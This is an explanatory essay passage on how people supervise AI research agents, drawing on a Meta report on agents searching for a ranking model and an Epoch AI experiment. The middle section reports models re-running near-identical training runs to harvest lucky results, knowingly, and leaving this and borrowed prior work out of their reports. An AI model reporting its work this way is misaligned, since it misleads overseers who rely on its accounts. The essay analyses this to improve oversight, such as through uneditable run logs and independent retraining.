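Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time, because a decline may mean that they have started to defer to it. SmartPause responds to the same decline by asking for review less often. Planted errors can help show whether reviewers are still checking the work. A laboratory could let SmartPause skip a stage only while its reviewer keeps catching these errors, and could also have it pause at random at stages with a clean record. The *AutoResearchClaw* experiments didn't test SmartPause separately, and they used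 a script in place of a human reviewer, so they couldn't have shown whether people become more deferential.

### 1,097 candidates in 31 days

Human engineers supervised the agents in *MLE Agents*, a report from Meta published in November 2026. The agents worked on a model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar, before they type anything. In each round, a language model gathered ideas, picked about seven changes, and wrote the code in seven further calls. The new models then trained side by side, along with a control run that measured how much results vary by chance. A typical run took three and a half hours.

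In 31 days the agents tested 1,097 candidates and kept 325, each building on those before it. When Meta tried the final model on live traffic, people made 0.23% (±0.15 points) more searches than with the existing model. That is a useful gain for a service that handles over a billion requests a day. The team had never tried several of the changes behind it, although they came from published research.

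The live test is much better evidence than the 325 that the final model was an improvement, because a candidate could survive by chance. To survive, it had to beat its control run by 0.0005, the average difference between earlier control runs. If such differences follow a bell curve, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The agents later withdrew at least one change they had kept, after 18 more experiments showed that it did harm. *MLE Agents* therefore describes the 325 as search decisions.

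The engineers intervened by editing what the agents would read or run in the next round. *MLE Agents* gives four examples from the development of the system's two versions.

| What the engineers noticed | What they did |
|---|---|
| The objective rewarded easy predictions | Replaced it |
| Progress had stalled | Suggested specific ideas, such as a new component for processing content |
| Tuning the training algorithm had failed eight times out of eight | Listed it as a failed direction and pointed the agents towards the model's design |
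| Some candidates might be impractical to deploy | Tightened the training limits, for example by shortening the warm-up phase from 300,000 steps to 200,000 |

Replacing the objective probably mattered most. The first version of the system scored models on how well they predicted clicks. Many clicks are easy to predict because the person already knows where they want to go, and a model can improve its score on these without helping anyone. Improvements in the score often did not carry over to live traffic. More searching would not have exposed the fault, because the system scored every candidate with the same measure.

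The engineers looked at which offline scores had gone along with better results in past live tests, and chose a new objective:

objective = 0.3 × error in predicting clicks + 0.7 × error in predicting later actions

Later actions are what people do after the click. The agents searched for models with a lower total.

None of the four interventions paused the search. *MLE Agents* describes the new objective as part of the redesign between the first and second versions, so the engineers had set it before the search over the 1,097 candidates began. They acted much like the credit manager who sets the cost of a missed default in one afternoon and then leaves the search alone, but they had seen an earlier search go wrong.

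Even the better objective left out loading time, so nothing in it required the agents to limit or report delays. In the live test, the new model made the page slower to appear. The engineers found the delay because Meta checks loading time in every such test, and they accepted it in exchange for the extra searches. They could have given the agents a limit on loading time, as Thornton and colleagues had set a limit on memory for Auto-WEKA, but only if someone had thought of the problem beforehand.

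Meta didn't run a campaign without the engineers' steering, so how much it contributed is unknown. The agents kept 29.6% of candidates in the main campaign, compared with 15.6% in the first version's run on the same model. But the two runs had different objectives, numbers of candidates and instructions, so the increase doesn't show how much any one intervention helped. The best model appeared well before the end of the search, and an engineer who had stopped it then would have saved a good part of its 360,000 hours of processor time.

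### What the agents left out of their reports

Meta's engineers could check the agents' work against a live test and a record of every run, but many supervisors will mostly see an agent's own account of its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI that shows how misleading such accounts can be.

Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, which neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after accounting for slower training and for the part of the gain that came from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method didn't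 improve performance.

Both models reported better results than that. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, and their working notes show awareness that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's report didn't mention them. Both reports also described their methods in detail as if they were new and effective, and barely mentioned the earlier work they drew on.

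A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, continued the pattern. It got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably learned about in training, and its report left out where the idea came from. This evidence comes from a single research problem, so it can't show how often agents write such reports.

Owen and Bye point out that the reports weren't directly untrue, so a supervisor could check every sentence against the records and find nothing false. The software in *AutoResearchClaw* that traces each number to a measurement would probably pass these results as well, because the lucky runs took place. The supervisor needs to know how many runs the best one was chosen from. An ordinary AutoML log contains that number, but an agent that writes its own summary can leave it out.

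Supervisors therefore need a log of every run, kept where the agent can't edit it, and someone has to compare the agent's report with that log. They can also have someone with no stake in the result retrain the final method from scratch several times. Luck doesn't carry over to new runs, so retraining would have exposed Fable 5's method without anyone reading its notes. Epoch AI's researchers did have to read the notes to learn that the models knew what they were doing, but an agent's notes don't always faithfully explain why it acted.

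Automated checkers may take over some of the reading. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well language models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The share of errors caught by the best model rose from about 30% to 99% over the eighteen months to July 2026. But a checker that sees only the finished report may not detect that the report leaves out a run.

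### A few interventions or closer review?

*AutoResearchClaw* and *MLE Agents* both favour a small number of human interventions at the points where they have the most influence. Meta's experience strongly supports this, because the new objective changed how the agents judged all 1,097 candidates. Approving or rejecting individual candidates by the old score could not have had the same effect, however many were reviewed. Frequent approvals also encourage automation bias and delay a search that could otherwise run overnight.

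People have even less to add during a search when success is easy to measure. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work unattended on reducing the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the others, although no run produced a fundamentally new method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cautions that success on such narrow tasks is weak evidence that agents can do research whose answers are hard to check.

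Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone has to follow an agent's work while it happens, because the agent can go wrong in ways that don't show in its final output. But people who mostly watch lose track of the situation and lose the skills they would need to step in. This loss can reinforce itself if developers train the next version on people's approvals, because tired reviewers reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

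Mitchell and colleagues consider several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan, which demands much more attention. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these help, but argue that no display prevents fatigue and that a fluent explanation can make people trust work they should question.

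This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and early studies of people who write with AI. It is still an open question whether a year of supervising agents makes an engineer worse at supervising them.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues don't want a person to approve every step. They treat expert attention as scarce, and recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, reviewing related changes in batches, and having people record their own view before seeing the agent's. They also want people to take breaks, change tasks and regularly do the work without AI.

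They differ over what people should do between interventions. Supervision at Meta took more effort than the number of interventions suggests. The engineers could replace the objective only because they had worked out why good scores weren't leading to good live results, and they redirected the agents after following eight failures in a row. In *AutoResearchClaw*, whoever wrote the script had already decided which six stages mattered and what to say at each. If a lender planned six interventions a year but had nobody follow the search in between, the people intervening would lack the knowledge needed to make those interventions useful.

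Closer review may also take less time than it seems. Five minutes on each of Meta's 1,097 candidates comes to about 91 hours, or three hours a day for the whole campaign. That is little next to 360,000 hours of processor time, but this kind of routine wears people down, and five minutes is short for reviewing unfamiliar code. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 325 changes that survived would take about 108 hours. An engineer who did that would know what was in the final model, and might have asked about the additions' effect on loading time before the live test revealed it.
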